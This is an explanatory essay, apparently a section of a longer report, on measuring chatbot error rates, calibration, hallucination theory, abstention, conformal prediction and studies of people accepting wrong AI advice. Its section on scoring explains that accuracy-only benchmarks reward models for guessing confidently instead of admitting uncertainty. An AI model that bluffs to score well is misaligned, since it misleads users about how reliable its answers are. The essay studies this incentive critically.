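Testers prefer hard questions because a test can't show which system is better if every system gets nearly everything right. Haas and colleagues note that older question sets had stopped being useful for that reason. Even sets that start from users' real interests are filtered for difficulty. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes 2,104 factual questions on things that users care about, but its builders kept only the ones that were challenging for several freely available models. Such a test is useful for ranking systems, but the builders didn't design its error rate to be multiplied by the number of people who use them.

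### What the companies could measure

A fairly small sample would be enough to measure an error rate of several percent. If a company drew 1,000 answers at random from real use and experts found 5% of them wrong, the true rate would very likely be between 3.6% and 6.4%. That would be a more precise guide to everyday use than anything in the table above, because the questions would be ones people actually ask.

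Outsiders can't draw such a sample. Sap told Ortiz that he particularly worries about wrong answers to health searches, but that these are hard to study without knowing what people type into Google. David Bader, the computer scientist who called scale the real concern, complained that Google disputes Oumi's figure without having published independently verified accuracy data. His complaint is fair, because Google's strongest objection is that outsiders' test questions don't represent real searches, and Google has the records of those searches.

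OpenAI has published a little more. It reported a 71% fall in flagged health responses in real use, but didn't give the starting rate. Automatic monitoring also misses errors when the monitor has learned the same false fact as the chatbot.

Even a complete record of conversations wouldn't show how many users were misled. If someone reads a wrong dose and closes the chat, the record is the same whether they believed it or checked with a pharmacist.

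### Errors too rare for a test to catch

Some errors are so serious that even a rate far below 1% matters, and rates that low are much harder to measure. Suppose a system gives *n* answers in a test and none contains a dangerous error. If the answers are independent and the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher rate would produce at least one error more than 95% of the time. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to *e*⁻ⁿᵖ (*e* ≈ 2.718), which equals 0.05 when *np* is about 3. The bound is therefore roughly 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three.

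Xu and colleagues rechecked 60 of the claims their software had marked as unsupported, conflicting or contradicted, and agreed with the software every time. By the same rule, up to 5% of such verdicts could still be wrong.

A perfect score on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions would rule out error rates above about 1 in 1,440 on questions of that kind. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 answers without an error. Even a rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce 400 dangerous answers a day among 40 million daily health questions. At that rate, a test with 4,326 questions would have a 96% chance of finding no dangerous answers.

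Somebody also has to grade the 300,000 answers. At two minutes each, that would take one expert 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. An AI grader is faster, and people could weed out its false alarms by hand, but the errors it misses are a bigger problem. If it misses half of all errors, finding none in 300,000 answers rules out only error rates above 1 in 50,000. To measure how many it misses, the testers would need many known examples of these rare errors.

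Repeating questions doesn't help much. If testers collect 100 answers to each of 3,000 questions, but the system makes the same mistake nearly every time it gets a particular question, they have in effect run only 3,000 tests, and the bound is 1 in 1,000. Testers must also start over, at least in part, with each new model, because its rare errors may be different.

Testers can check fewer answers if they concentrate on the questions where a dangerous error is most likely. If all such errors came from 1% of questions, an overall rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean a rate of 1 in 1,000 within that group, and 3,000 answers without a dangerous error would be enough to rule out a higher rate. But this works only if the other 99% are safe, which the testers have to assume. They could easily have put the question from the patient who left out "the worst headache I've ever had" in the wrong group, because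 it looked like a question about an ordinary headache.

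## If a system's stated confidence is accurate, why can a confident answer still be wrong?

Testers can't find every rare error in advance, but a system could still help its users by attaching a confidence to each answer, so that they know which ones to check. The confidence would have to be accurate, and the usual standard for that is *calibration*. A system is calibrated if, for every confidence level *p*,

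P(correct | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*

A calibrated system gets 90% of its answers right when it states 90% confidence, 60% when it states 60%, and so on. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses the example of a weather forecaster. On the days when a calibrated forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time.

Calibration describes groups of answers, so a single answer can be wrong even when its stated confidence is accurate. If a calibrated system gives a million answers at 99% confidence, about 10,000 of them will be wrong, and those will have the same stated confidence as the correct ones.

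### Two calibrated systems

A system's stated confidence can be calibrated without being useful. Suppose System A gives 91% confidence to every answer, while System B gives 99% to four answers in five and 59% to the rest. Both are calibrated, and both are right 91% of the time.

| Answers | Number per 100 | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System A, at 91% | 100 | 9 |
| System B, at 99% | 80 | 0.8 |
| System B, at 59% | 20 | 8.2 |

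Someone with time to check 20 answers in every 100 can catch most of System B's errors by checking its low-confidence answers. If the checks reveal every error, that catches 8.2 of the 9 errors. System A gives no reason to check one answer over another, so 20 checks catch 1.8 errors on average.

The other 0.8 errors are much harder to catch because they are among the answers that look safest. If System B answered the 40 million daily health questions in the earlier illustration, and users caught every error among the answers marked 59%, they would still receive 320,000 wrong answers a day marked 99%.

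*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the term *discrimination* for a confidence score's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, which System B has and System A lacks. A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. System A's AUROC is 0.5, no better than a coin toss, and System B's is 0.89. In the published studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, the values for realistic factual questions mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85, so System B is a rather optimistic example, although some of the models in those studies, such as GPT-4, are old.

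### Calibrated overall, overconfident on one topic

Researchers often measure calibration with the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. They sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, for example 80–90% and 90–100%. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and then they average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

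ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *n*) × |average confidence in bin *b* − share right in bin *b*|

Here *n*_b is the number of answers in the bin and *n* is the total. Systems A and B both have an ECE of zero, but their *Brier scores* differ. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. System A scores 0.082 and System B scores 0.056.

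A system can also have a low ECE because it is underconfident on some topics and overconfident on others. Suppose it gives 90% confidence to 1,000 answers, of which 800 are about common illnesses and 200 are about drug interactions. It gets 760 of the first group right and 140 of the second. That is 900 out of 1,000, so the system is perfectly calibrated overall, but it is right only 70% of the time about drug interactions. A patient who takes eight medicines and asks mostly about how they interact will get about three times as many wrong answers as the stated confidence implies. The same thing can happen to a group of users, such as people who write in a language that was rare in the training text.

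The choice of bins can also hide errors. If half the answers in a bin have 81% confidence and are right 89% of the time, and the other half have 89% confidence and are right 81% of the time, the bin averages 85% on both measures and shows no gap. Splitting it at 85% confidence reveals a gap of eight points in each half. Testers can use narrower bins and examine each topic separately, but each split leaves fewer answers for measuring the gap.

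Even a thorough test measures a system's calibration only on the questions in the test. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) notes that a model's assessment of its own answers becomes less reliable when the questions differ from those on which researchers developed it. A company that calibrates its system on exam questions therefore can't assume that answers given with 90% confidence will still be right 90% of the time when a worried parent types half a sentence.

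### How well calibrated are recent models?

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to answer 200 multiple-choice questions and give a probability that each answer was right. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model has almost no way of knowing, such as the color of a kiosk on a particular Madrid street corner on a particular day. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875.

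Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than if they had guessed at random and stated 25% confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%. It was severely overconfident about spatial questions and the wording of books. The best models were slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions, where they stated 25% but were right more often than that.

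A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, but one person is too small a sample to represent people in general. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also wrote the questions to expose particular kinds of miscalibration, so the scores are probably worse than they would be on ordinary questions. The test still shows that models released within a few months of each other, including two from the same company, can differ enormously in how reliable their stated confidence is.

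A stated probability is text that the model generates. According to *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, a model learns how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often it is right. (The paper argues for a rival kind of model, but this point doesn't depend on that.) *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether they are right or wrong.

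*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that researchers could read a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy from a model's internal activity, and that this estimate was almost unrelated to the confidence the model stated. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal estimate substantially reduced the calibration error. Some overconfidence can therefore probably be fixed without teaching the model new facts, but a better-calibrated model would still get some of its 99%-confident answers wrong.

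### Why learning from text produces false statements

Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* uses "calibrated" to describe how often a model produces a statement, not the confidence it displays. A model is calibrated in this sense if the statements it produces with a given probability have, on average, the same probability in real text. The title therefore does not mean that accurate stated confidence causes errors, though it may seem to suggest this.

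For example, suppose the training text contains 1,000 mentions of people's birthdays, all correct, and 200 of these are birthdays mentioned only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical rule, uses the share of items seen only once to estimate how much is still unseen. Here it implies that about 20% of further mentions would concern birthdays that are not in the training text. If a model imitates the text well, about 20% of its birthday statements will therefore be about unseen birthdays. Nothing in the text reveals those dates, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of these statements will be false.

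The result is a lower limit on the share of false statements, or hallucination rate:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small correction terms

The correction terms are small when there is a lot of training text and when false statements of the relevant kind far outnumber true ones. The proof applies only to *arbitrary* facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday, if that person doesn't have one every Tuesday. It also assumes that each document contains at most one such fact, that the training text contains no errors, that the model writes without responding to a question, and that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others. There is no statistical reason for a model to make errors in arithmetic, which is not arbitrary, or about facts that the training text repeats many times.

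That last exception is awkward, because invented book and article references are among the best-known hallucinations, and most publications appear in many places. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) that a neural network, the kind of program that underlies a language model, may store titles less reliably than a database does.

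*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) and its later version in *Nature* extend the argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". The proof uses the model as a classifier, which labels a statement valid if the model's probability of producing it exceeds a cutoff. It tests this classifier on a set in which half the statements are true and half are randomly chosen falsehoods. The model's rate of false statements must then be at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus terms for miscalibration and for the ratio of valid to false answers. If the classifier fails to recognize 20% of the true statements and makes no other mistakes, it is wrong on 10% of the whole set. The lower bound before those subtractions is then about 20%, the same figure as in the birthday example.

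In one example, the model DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Adam Kalai's own birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It answered July 3, June 15 and January 1, but his birthday is in the autumn. A model could give the same dates and still have calibrated *stated* confidence if it attached about a 0.3% probability to each. The theorem explains why a model would produce a false birthday, but the model could still label its answer a wild guess.

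The theorem also doesn't prove that every AI system must hallucinate, as Kalai and Vempala point out. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never would, which has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem doesn't rule this out because the system's output doesn't resemble ordinary text, which makes it badly calibrated in the theorem's sense. The theory applies most directly to a model after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, which teaches it to predict text. GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after pretraining and noticeably less so after later training, although that training reduced its hallucinations.

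It is less clear how closely the bound describes real models. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, studied how one-off facts, miscalibration and hallucination are related, and found that the strength of each effect varied a lot with the model and the data. So 20% one-off facts doesn't mean that 20% of statements will be false. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one version of the bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. The more widely quoted version avoids this by also assuming that unseen statements are about equally probable. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) explains errors through limited storage instead of unseen facts. Both causes could easily operate together.

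### When should a system decline to answer?

Later training could teach a model to *abstain*, or decline to answer, when its confidence is too low. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, and abstaining never scores higher than guessing. Of ten popular tests they reviewed in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

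A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is positive only when

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

A penalty of 1 makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. With a threshold of 75%, System A would answer everything and get 9 in 100 wrong. System B would answer 80 of the 100 and get 0.8 wrong, at the cost of withholding 11.8 right answers. With a threshold of 95%, System A would never answer at all. If wrongly telling a patient to stay home were 999 times as bad as a right answer is good, the threshold would be 99.9%, and even System B should abstain every time. (That assumes abstaining does no harm, but a patient who gets no answer may well stay home anyway.)

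Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, the set of hard questions that Oumi used for Google's summaries. The models could decline to answer, and the instructions stated how much credit they would get for doing so. When that credit was equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points for each wrong answer and gaining 1 for each right one, all four models scored below zero and would have done better by never answering. At the 3-point penalty, a score below zero means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right.

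The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Under the ordinary instructions, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28% of questions to 9%, but its right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. The safer version therefore scores worse on accuracy, the usual measure, and this is the paper's main criticism of that measure. The experiment shows that accuracy scores favor guessing, but not how much of today's hallucination results from companies trying to raise those scores. Companies are free to train their models against a different measure, including OpenAI, where three of the paper's four authors worked.

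OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. Yona and colleagues reply that abstaining can mean withholding many correct answers. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce the error rate to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the usual range, it would still withhold about 28%, and the loss falls below 5% only at 0.95 or above. They would prefer the model to hedge its doubtful answers, which helps only if users take the hedge seriously. They accept that neither abstaining nor hedging catches errors the model is confident about.

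Some errors don't show up in the model's uncertainty because the question itself is ambiguous or incomplete. Kalai and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about phones and gets an answer about cellphones when they meant landlines. Similarly, a system could be calibrated on questions as people type them and still give confident but wrong advice to the patient who left out "the worst headache I've ever had."

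### What would count as a guarantee?

A guarantee has to cover each individual answer, and someone must be able to confirm it without relying on the model's judgment. For some questions, a calculation can provide such a guarantee. In ten separate trials, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered "2" or "3". A one-line program that counts letters returns the correct answer, one, every time.

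A correct calculation can start from a wrong premise. Suppose the dose of a medicine is 15 milligrams per kilogram, and a parent tells the chatbot that a child weighs 20 kilograms. The calculator correctly returns 300 milligrams. But if the scale was showing pounds, the child weighs about 9 kilograms and should get 136 milligrams, less than half the calculated dose.

Software can guarantee that an answer matches an authoritative record, such as a medicine's official label, only if it copies the entry directly. A model that paraphrases the entry may introduce an error. Even a copied answer can be wrong if the record is out of date, or if the entry is for tablets when the patient has the syrup.

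Mathematics offers the strictest check. A proof assistant, a program such as Lean, confirms that each step of a proof follows logically from the stated assumptions. If the proof passes, it doesn't matter whether a professor or an unreliable chatbot wrote it. But the formal statement may not match the question someone wanted answered. For example, a proof that a car will stop within 40 meters on a dry road doesn't show that it will stop within that distance on ice.

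Most of what people ask chatbots has no such check. No calculation or official record can settle whether a particular headache needs a hospital.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* offers a weaker guarantee for uncertain questions like these. It produces a list of possible answers and guarantees how often the list will include the right one.

Suppose a hospital wants a program to list possible diagnoses, with the right one included at least 90% of the time. The hospital collects 99 past cases in which doctors established the diagnosis. For each case, a model scores how badly the true diagnosis fits the symptoms. The hospital sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the 90th as a cutoff. For a new patient, the program lists every diagnosis that scores at or below the cutoff.

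If the new patient resembles the old ones, the score of her true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when it joins the other 99. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of falling at or below the cutoff. In general, with *n* past cases and an allowed miss rate of α, the cutoff is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and

P(right answer is on the list) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but a poor model produces longer lists. A list that includes both tension headache and bleeding in the brain may satisfy the guarantee without helping the patient decide whether to go to hospital.

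The main assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that the old and new cases are equally probable in any order. It fails if the past cases came from an emergency room and the new ones come from people typing at home, who are probably less ill and describe their symptoms differently. It can also fail over time, as new diseases and treatments appear.

Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over patients. If nine patients in ten have common conditions, the list could include the right diagnosis for 95% of them but only 45% of patients with rare conditions, and the average would still be 90%. The hospital could set a separate cutoff for each group if it has enough past cases and can tell which group a new patient belongs to before diagnosis.

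Guaranteeing a very low miss rate, like testing for rare errors, takes many cases. To guarantee a miss rate of 1 in 100,000 without listing every diagnosis, the hospital would need at least 99,999 past cases. Chatbots are harder still, because they answer in free text and nobody can list every possible answer. Researchers have adapted the method to decide when a language model should abstain, but the guarantee is again an average, and some of the answers the model does give will be wrong.

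## What do people do when an AI answer is wrong?

Some wrong answers will reach users with high confidence and no sign of the error in the text. In experiments, most people accept the wrong answer, but the share ranges from about 20% to more than 95%, depending on how sure they were beforehand and whether anyone tells them when the AI has been wrong.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer for the price of the ball is ten cents, but the right answer is five.

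In the first of their three experiments, 359 people solved seven such puzzles in a university laboratory. A third worked alone, and the others could choose to use a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, each time with a short explanation.

Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People who had the chatbot were more confident overall than those working alone (77% against 65%), even though it was wrong about half the time.

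Shaw and Nave also report that people followed 73% of wrong answers across all three experiments, which included 1,372 participants and 9,593 attempts at a puzzle. The 80% comes from the first experiment alone, as Shaw confirmed in an interview for *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026). The pooled figure includes some people who worked under conditions that the researchers had designed to change their behavior. In the second experiment, about half the participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, about half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and saw immediately whether they had got it right. This group rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% in the group without pay or feedback, so it lowered the pooled figure. Everyone else followed between 72% and 80% of wrong answers.

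Pay and feedback always came together, so the experiment can't show which of them made people more careful. Feedback seems the more likely cause, because it would have revealed after a few puzzles that this chatbot was often wrong. Even then, participants followed 58% of its wrong answers.

### How many would have been wrong anyway?

People who worked alone solved only 45.8% of the puzzles, and many would have come up with the chatbot's wrong answer themselves. So a follow rate of 80% doesn't mean that the chatbot gave 80% of people a false belief they would otherwise have avoided.

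With a chatbot available, people solved 71.0% of the puzzles when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. When it was wrong, they got about 14 fewer right answers per 100 puzzles than they would have without it. They consulted it on only 53% of those puzzles, and it presumably had no effect on the rest, so the loss was about 27 right answers per 100 consultations. People followed the wrong advice in 80 of every 100 consultations, and in roughly 27 of those 80 they would have solved the puzzle without it.

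Access to the chatbot even helped on balance. Averaged over right and wrong advice, people with access solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people without it. If people had kept treating its answers the same way, access would have done more harm than good only if the chatbot had been wrong on more than about 64% of puzzles. That threshold is high because the puzzles are hard. On a task that people usually get right by themselves, an unreliable chatbot can correct far fewer mistakes and mislead far more people who would otherwise have been right.

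Nave sets a stricter standard in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026): a good system should help people when it is right without harming them when it is wrong.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

A person who isn't sure can also decline to answer, which Shaw and Nave didn't measure. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline any question. They chose details that people rarely write about online, and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of them wrong.

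In the first of five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. A second experiment replaced the live model with wrong answers prepared in advance, in case technical failures had affected the first result. People without AI declined 44% of the questions, and those with it declined 3%. The drop appeared in all five experiments, which had 3,132 participants in total. In one of them, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as a search summary does, and the share of declined questions fell from 35% to 1%.

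One experiment also asked people how confident they were. Half of its participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one.

| | Right answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 28% | 30 |
| AI, no money at stake | 10% | 76 |
| No AI, money at stake | 33% | 38 |
| AI, money at stake | 17% | 74 |

Marcoccia and colleagues say in their summary that people with AI were right about a third as often and nearly twice as confident. In this experiment, the accuracy figure fits only the people with no money at stake, whose confidence rose to about two and a half times its former level. Confidence nearly doubled only among those with money at stake.

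The money did make people somewhat more careful. They asked the AI for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4. In a later experiment that reminded people of the stakes before every question, those with AI declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%, still far below the 41% that people without AI declined.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that since the advice was nearly always wrong, relying on it can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, but the participants didn't know how often it was wrong. Many had probably used chatbots that answer film questions well. When the researchers tried newer models, including GPT-5.5, the models failed the hardest question but often got the others right. The participants' choice to answer was also reasonable given what they believed. Because gains and losses were equal, answering was worthwhile on average at any confidence above 50%,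 and their average confidence was 74%. Their mistake was being so confident. They seem to have treated an AI answer as strong evidence without considering whether an AI was likely to know the color of a football shirt.

### Learning that an AI is unreliable

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people become warier after seeing an AI make mistakes. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. They then discussed five of them with an AI adviser that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, true or not.

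In the third experiment, the last of the five questions was one the participant had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The adviser always argued for the wrong option. The table shows the share of participants who switched to it.

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Participants saw the right answer after each question | Participants never saw the right answers |
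|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. The gap between 48% and 38% could well be due to chance, so it doesn't show that people prefer a bad adviser. Both figures are rates of accepting bad advice, because all the advice on this question was bad.

With feedback, participants learned to distrust the adviser that had always been wrong. They also learned to trust the one that had always been right, and two thirds of them then gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of on its advice. Feedback seems to protect people from a system that is often wrong but make them more vulnerable to occasional errors from a good one.

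Participants without feedback could still recognize some bad arguments. On the first four questions, when the adviser disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it argued for the right answer and 48% of the time if it argued for the wrong one. Although they rejected many false claims, they didn't conclude that the adviser was unreliable, and they were no more suspicious of it on the next question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to judge the adviser.

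People were much easier to persuade when they knew little about the question. In the second experiment, participants received no feedback and had been unsure about the last question, with an average confidence of 23%. The adviser changed their minds roughly 89% of the time, regardless of its record, and it was as persuasive when arguing for a false answer as for a true one. This is probably closer to ordinary use than the third experiment, since people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know. Feedback helped only partly. In the first experiment, which also ended on a question participants were unsure about, an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of them.

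Much of the persuasion came from the adviser's explanations. In the third experiment, 42% of participants who had a conversation switched to the wrong option, compared with 17% of those who saw only one line stating the supposed answer.

In the fourth experiment, AI advisers brought participants to the assigned answer 83% of the time, compared with 65% for other participants playing the same role. The gap is probably due more to how well GPT-5 argues than to people trusting machines more than other people. The human advisers were amateurs who had to defend an assigned position, and about half the time they had chosen the opposite answer themselves.

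An ordinary chatbot isn't instructed to persuade people of a false answer. It may also back down when a user objects, which the AI advisers did in only 4% of conversations. When they did back down after disagreeing with a participant, their success rate fell from 71% to 8%. So the persuasion rates are probably higher than they would be for accidental errors when users argue back. These rates are less informative about users who read the answer without objecting.

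### Do people look anything up?

Jones and colleagues told participants not to use outside sources and excluded those who admitted using them, and Shaw and Nave gave their online participants a similar instruction. Both studies therefore measured what people accept when they can check an answer only by thinking about it.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 participants six factual questions with four options each. A chatbot's answer, with links to sources, appeared beside each question. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. Participants could open a Google search with a button next to the chatbot or visit any other site, and a browser extension they had agreed to install recorded which pages they opened.

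Most participants either checked every answer or checked none. Of these, 82 opened at least one ordinary web page (not a chatbot or an AI summary) for each of the six questions, and 63 never opened one. The other 54 participants checked some answers and not others. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. People also searched more when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot.

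In this experiment, people searched to check about the same share of the chatbot's wrong answers as of all its answers, and any difference was too small to detect. The two shares may differ in everyday use, where people probably check a frightening medical answer more often than a sports result.

Opening ordinary web pages didn't predict higher accuracy either. The study's design explains at least part of this. For the chatbot's wrong answers, Yazan and colleagues chose the most common misleading answer they found in search results, so a search could lead people to the same mistake. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was a tigress from Champawat, but the chatbot's answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito, which anyone who searches for the deadliest animal will soon come across. Checking should work better for errors that the first page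 of results plainly contradicts. People who are stuck may also open more pages, which would hide some of the benefit of checking.

Consulting another AI source did predict higher accuracy, but the benefit was clear only when the first chatbot had been right. When it had been wrong, there was no reliable improvement. A second AI seems to have reassured people about right answers more than it helped them correct wrong ones, which fits the evidence that different models often make the same mistakes.

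Hardly anyone followed the chatbot's links. These links made up about 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants opened, so those who checked nearly always ran their own search. People who don't open the links won't see when a linked page contradicts the answer, as the page that listed Yo-Yo Ma did in the test of Google's summaries.

Half the participants used a version of the chatbot that included emojis and opened with "Amazing question!". They agreed with its wrong answers more often than the other half did, but their accuracy wasn't measurably lower. Perhaps this is because people who rejected the chatbot's answer often picked another wrong option.

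These people probably checked more than they would in daily life, since they knew that software was recording their browsing and had a search button beside every answer. But a bonus of ten pence a question gave them little reason to care whether they were right.

### Why surveys of checking disagree

If a survey had asked these 199 people about their behavior afterwards and all had answered truthfully, the result would still have depended heavily on the question.

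| Survey question | Share answering yes |
|---|---|
| Did you open an ordinary web page for every answer? | 41% |
| Did you open one for at least one answer? | 68% |
| Did you ever do more than read the answer, such as ask the chatbot something else? | 87% |

The share of *answers* that people checked against an ordinary web page is between 46% and 64%, depending on how many questions the 54 people in the middle looked up. It would be accurate to report either that most people check AI answers or that most people don't always check them. The last row doesn't measure verification, because it includes people who only asked the same chatbot again.

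Published surveys differ in other ways, such as the period they ask about and what they count as a check. That may be why KFF found that 58% followed up with a provider, while West Health found that 84% saw one. A person can see a doctor for a routine appointment without mentioning what the chatbot said, so the higher figure may include many visits where the patient didn't check the chatbot's answer.

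People may also misreport what they do. Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension partly because participants might not disclose every source they had used. People probably remember checking an answer better than accepting one without thinking, which would inflate reported rates of checking.

Even people's honest opinions of an AI can be a poor guide to whether they follow its advice. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants who had talked to the adviser that was wrong four times in a row rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation. Their average rating was 2.5 out of 7, yet most of them had just followed its advice on the last question.

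### How far the experiments resemble ordinary use

In all these experiments the AI was wrong far more often than a current chatbot normally is, because a lower error rate would have produced too few wrong answers to study. Participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment consulted the chatbot about 900 times, so at an error rate of 1% they would have seen about nine wrong answers in total.

The high error rate could lower the acceptance rate by giving attentive participants more chances to become suspicious. But researchers also choose questions on which people are easily misled, such as puzzles with a tempting wrong answer or obscure film details, which could raise the acceptance rate.

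The experiments also involved low stakes. People relied less on wrong advice in the experiments that offered them money, but the sums were only 10 or 20 cents a question. We can't tell from these results how carefully someone would treat advice to stay home with a severe headache. Shaw told Dolan that his experiments were not "a complete map of AI use in the wild", and he and Nave plan field studies in medicine, law and education.

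Still, the results give some idea of the acceptance rate in the health illustration, which assumed that users believe 80% of the wrong answers no doctor catches. The rate in Shaw and Nave's first experiment was almost exactly the same, by coincidence. Using the 58% from their group with pay and feedback would reduce the number of misled users from 134,000 a day to about 97,000, a modest change compared with the uncertainty about the error rate.

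### Rejecting right answers

After consulting the chatbot, people in Shaw and Nave's first experiment accepted 80% of its wrong answers and rejected 7.3% of its right ones. In ordinary use, right answers are far more common than wrong ones, so the 7.3% rejection rate would apply to many more answers than the 80% acceptance rate.

Suppose people consult a chatbot 10,000 times, it is wrong 1% of the time, and they behave as they did in that experiment. They will accept about 80 wrong answers and reject about 720 right ones. The two mistakes would be equally common only if the chatbot were wrong about 8% of the time. People would probably reject fewer right answers from a chatbot they knew to be accurate, but rejecting right answers could still easily be the more common mistake. Someone who rejects a right answer may still reach the same conclusion through another source, and accepting one wrong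 answer about a drug dose may do more damage than rejecting many right ones.

People can also miss a right answer by not asking for it. On the puzzles where the chatbot would have been right, people who had access to it gave 29 wrong answers per 100. About four of these came from rejecting the chatbot's answer and about 25 from not consulting it. Not consulting it was understandable, since the chatbot was wrong half the time, but the same habit would make people miss more right answers with a more accurate chatbot.

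Doubting everything a little more doesn't solve the problem. After each question, Yazan and colleagues asked participants how difficult they thought it was for the chatbot. Those who rated it more difficult did better when the chatbot was wrong and worse when it was right. An increase of one standard deviation in this rating went with about 2.5 times the odds of a correct answer in the first case, and with odds almost 80% lower in the second. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the overall relationship was slightly negative. If the chatbot had been right nine times out of ten, doubt of this kind would have cost far more than it saved. (Participants gave the rating after answering, so it may partly reflect what they had found when they checked.)

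Shaw and Nave's group with pay and feedback rejected 42% of wrong advice instead of 20%, and only 8% of right advice instead of 12%. If those rates held over 10,000 consultations at an error rate of 1%, people would accept 22 fewer wrong answers and reject about 455 fewer right ones.

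## Do patients and doctors check medical answers from AI?

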